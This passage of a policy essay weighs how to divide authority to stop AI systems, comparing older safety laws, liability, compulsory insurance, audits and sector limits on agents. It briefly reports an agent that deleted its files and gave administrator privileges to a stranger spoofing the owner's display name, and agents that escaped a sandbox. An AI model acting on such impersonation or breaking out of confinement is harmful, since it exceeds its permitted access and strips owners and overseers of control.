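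Older safety laws offer ways to divide the authority to shut a system down. Under California's refinery rules, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit may order one. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because the secretary of labor must first ask a federal court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order for up to 60 days if a lawsuit isn't practicable.

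AI companies could let any employee raise an alarm, and could give trained staff the authority to stop the system immediately. The government could order a short stop that ended automatically unless a court extended it. If the June order had expired after ten days, officials would have had to show a judge their evidence by 22 June or let the models return. Ten days is long enough to hurt a company, so this would not prevent every abuse, but it would make an order based on weak evidence harder to keep in place.

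Whoever holds the power must also be able to prove their identity to the system. Perez cites a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Alternatives to a duty

Legislators could leave the design to companies and make them pay for the harm they cause. With full liability, the company that would have paid $10 million would owe $100 million, and its threshold for stopping would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent. But a company with only $30 million would lose all of it whether the harm reached $100 million or a stop limited it to $50 million, so it would have no financial reason to stop. Victims would also have to prove whose system harmed them, and it took Hugging Face days to learn whose agents had attacked it. Common Dreams argues that liability fails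 completely for catastrophic harm, because no later payment could make up for it.

Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money even if the company went bankrupt. An insurer could also require an agent to have a tested stop-button before covering it, or charge less if it has one, much as insurers ask warehouses to have sprinklers. But to set a price, the insurer needs to know how often such agents cause losses and how large those losses are, and there is little experience with the worst cases. The insurer would probably cap what it pays, so the largest losses would not be fully covered.

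Audits can find problems before anyone gets hurt and show that a stop-button works, but they can't replace one. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that constraints on developing and deploying advanced AI can be independently audited. But both the US and Britain had reviewed Fable before its release, and the dispute over its safeguards broke out three days later.

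The most direct alternative is to limit what a system may do. In IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, favours rules for each sector that address the harm AI does there. Such rules might require a bank to cap an agent's payments or a hospital to prevent an agent from changing prescriptions.

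Unlike stops, limits work even when nobody notices that something is wrong, so they avoid the problem of false alarms. But they make the system less useful, and somebody has to think of them in advance. OpenAI had confined its agents to a sandbox but still needed a stop when they escaped. For modest systems, a tight limit may be enough. An agent that can only buy office supplies, for at most $500 a day, can waste only $3,500 if nobody stops it for a week, a loss that would hardly justify a legal duty to keep a shutdown team.
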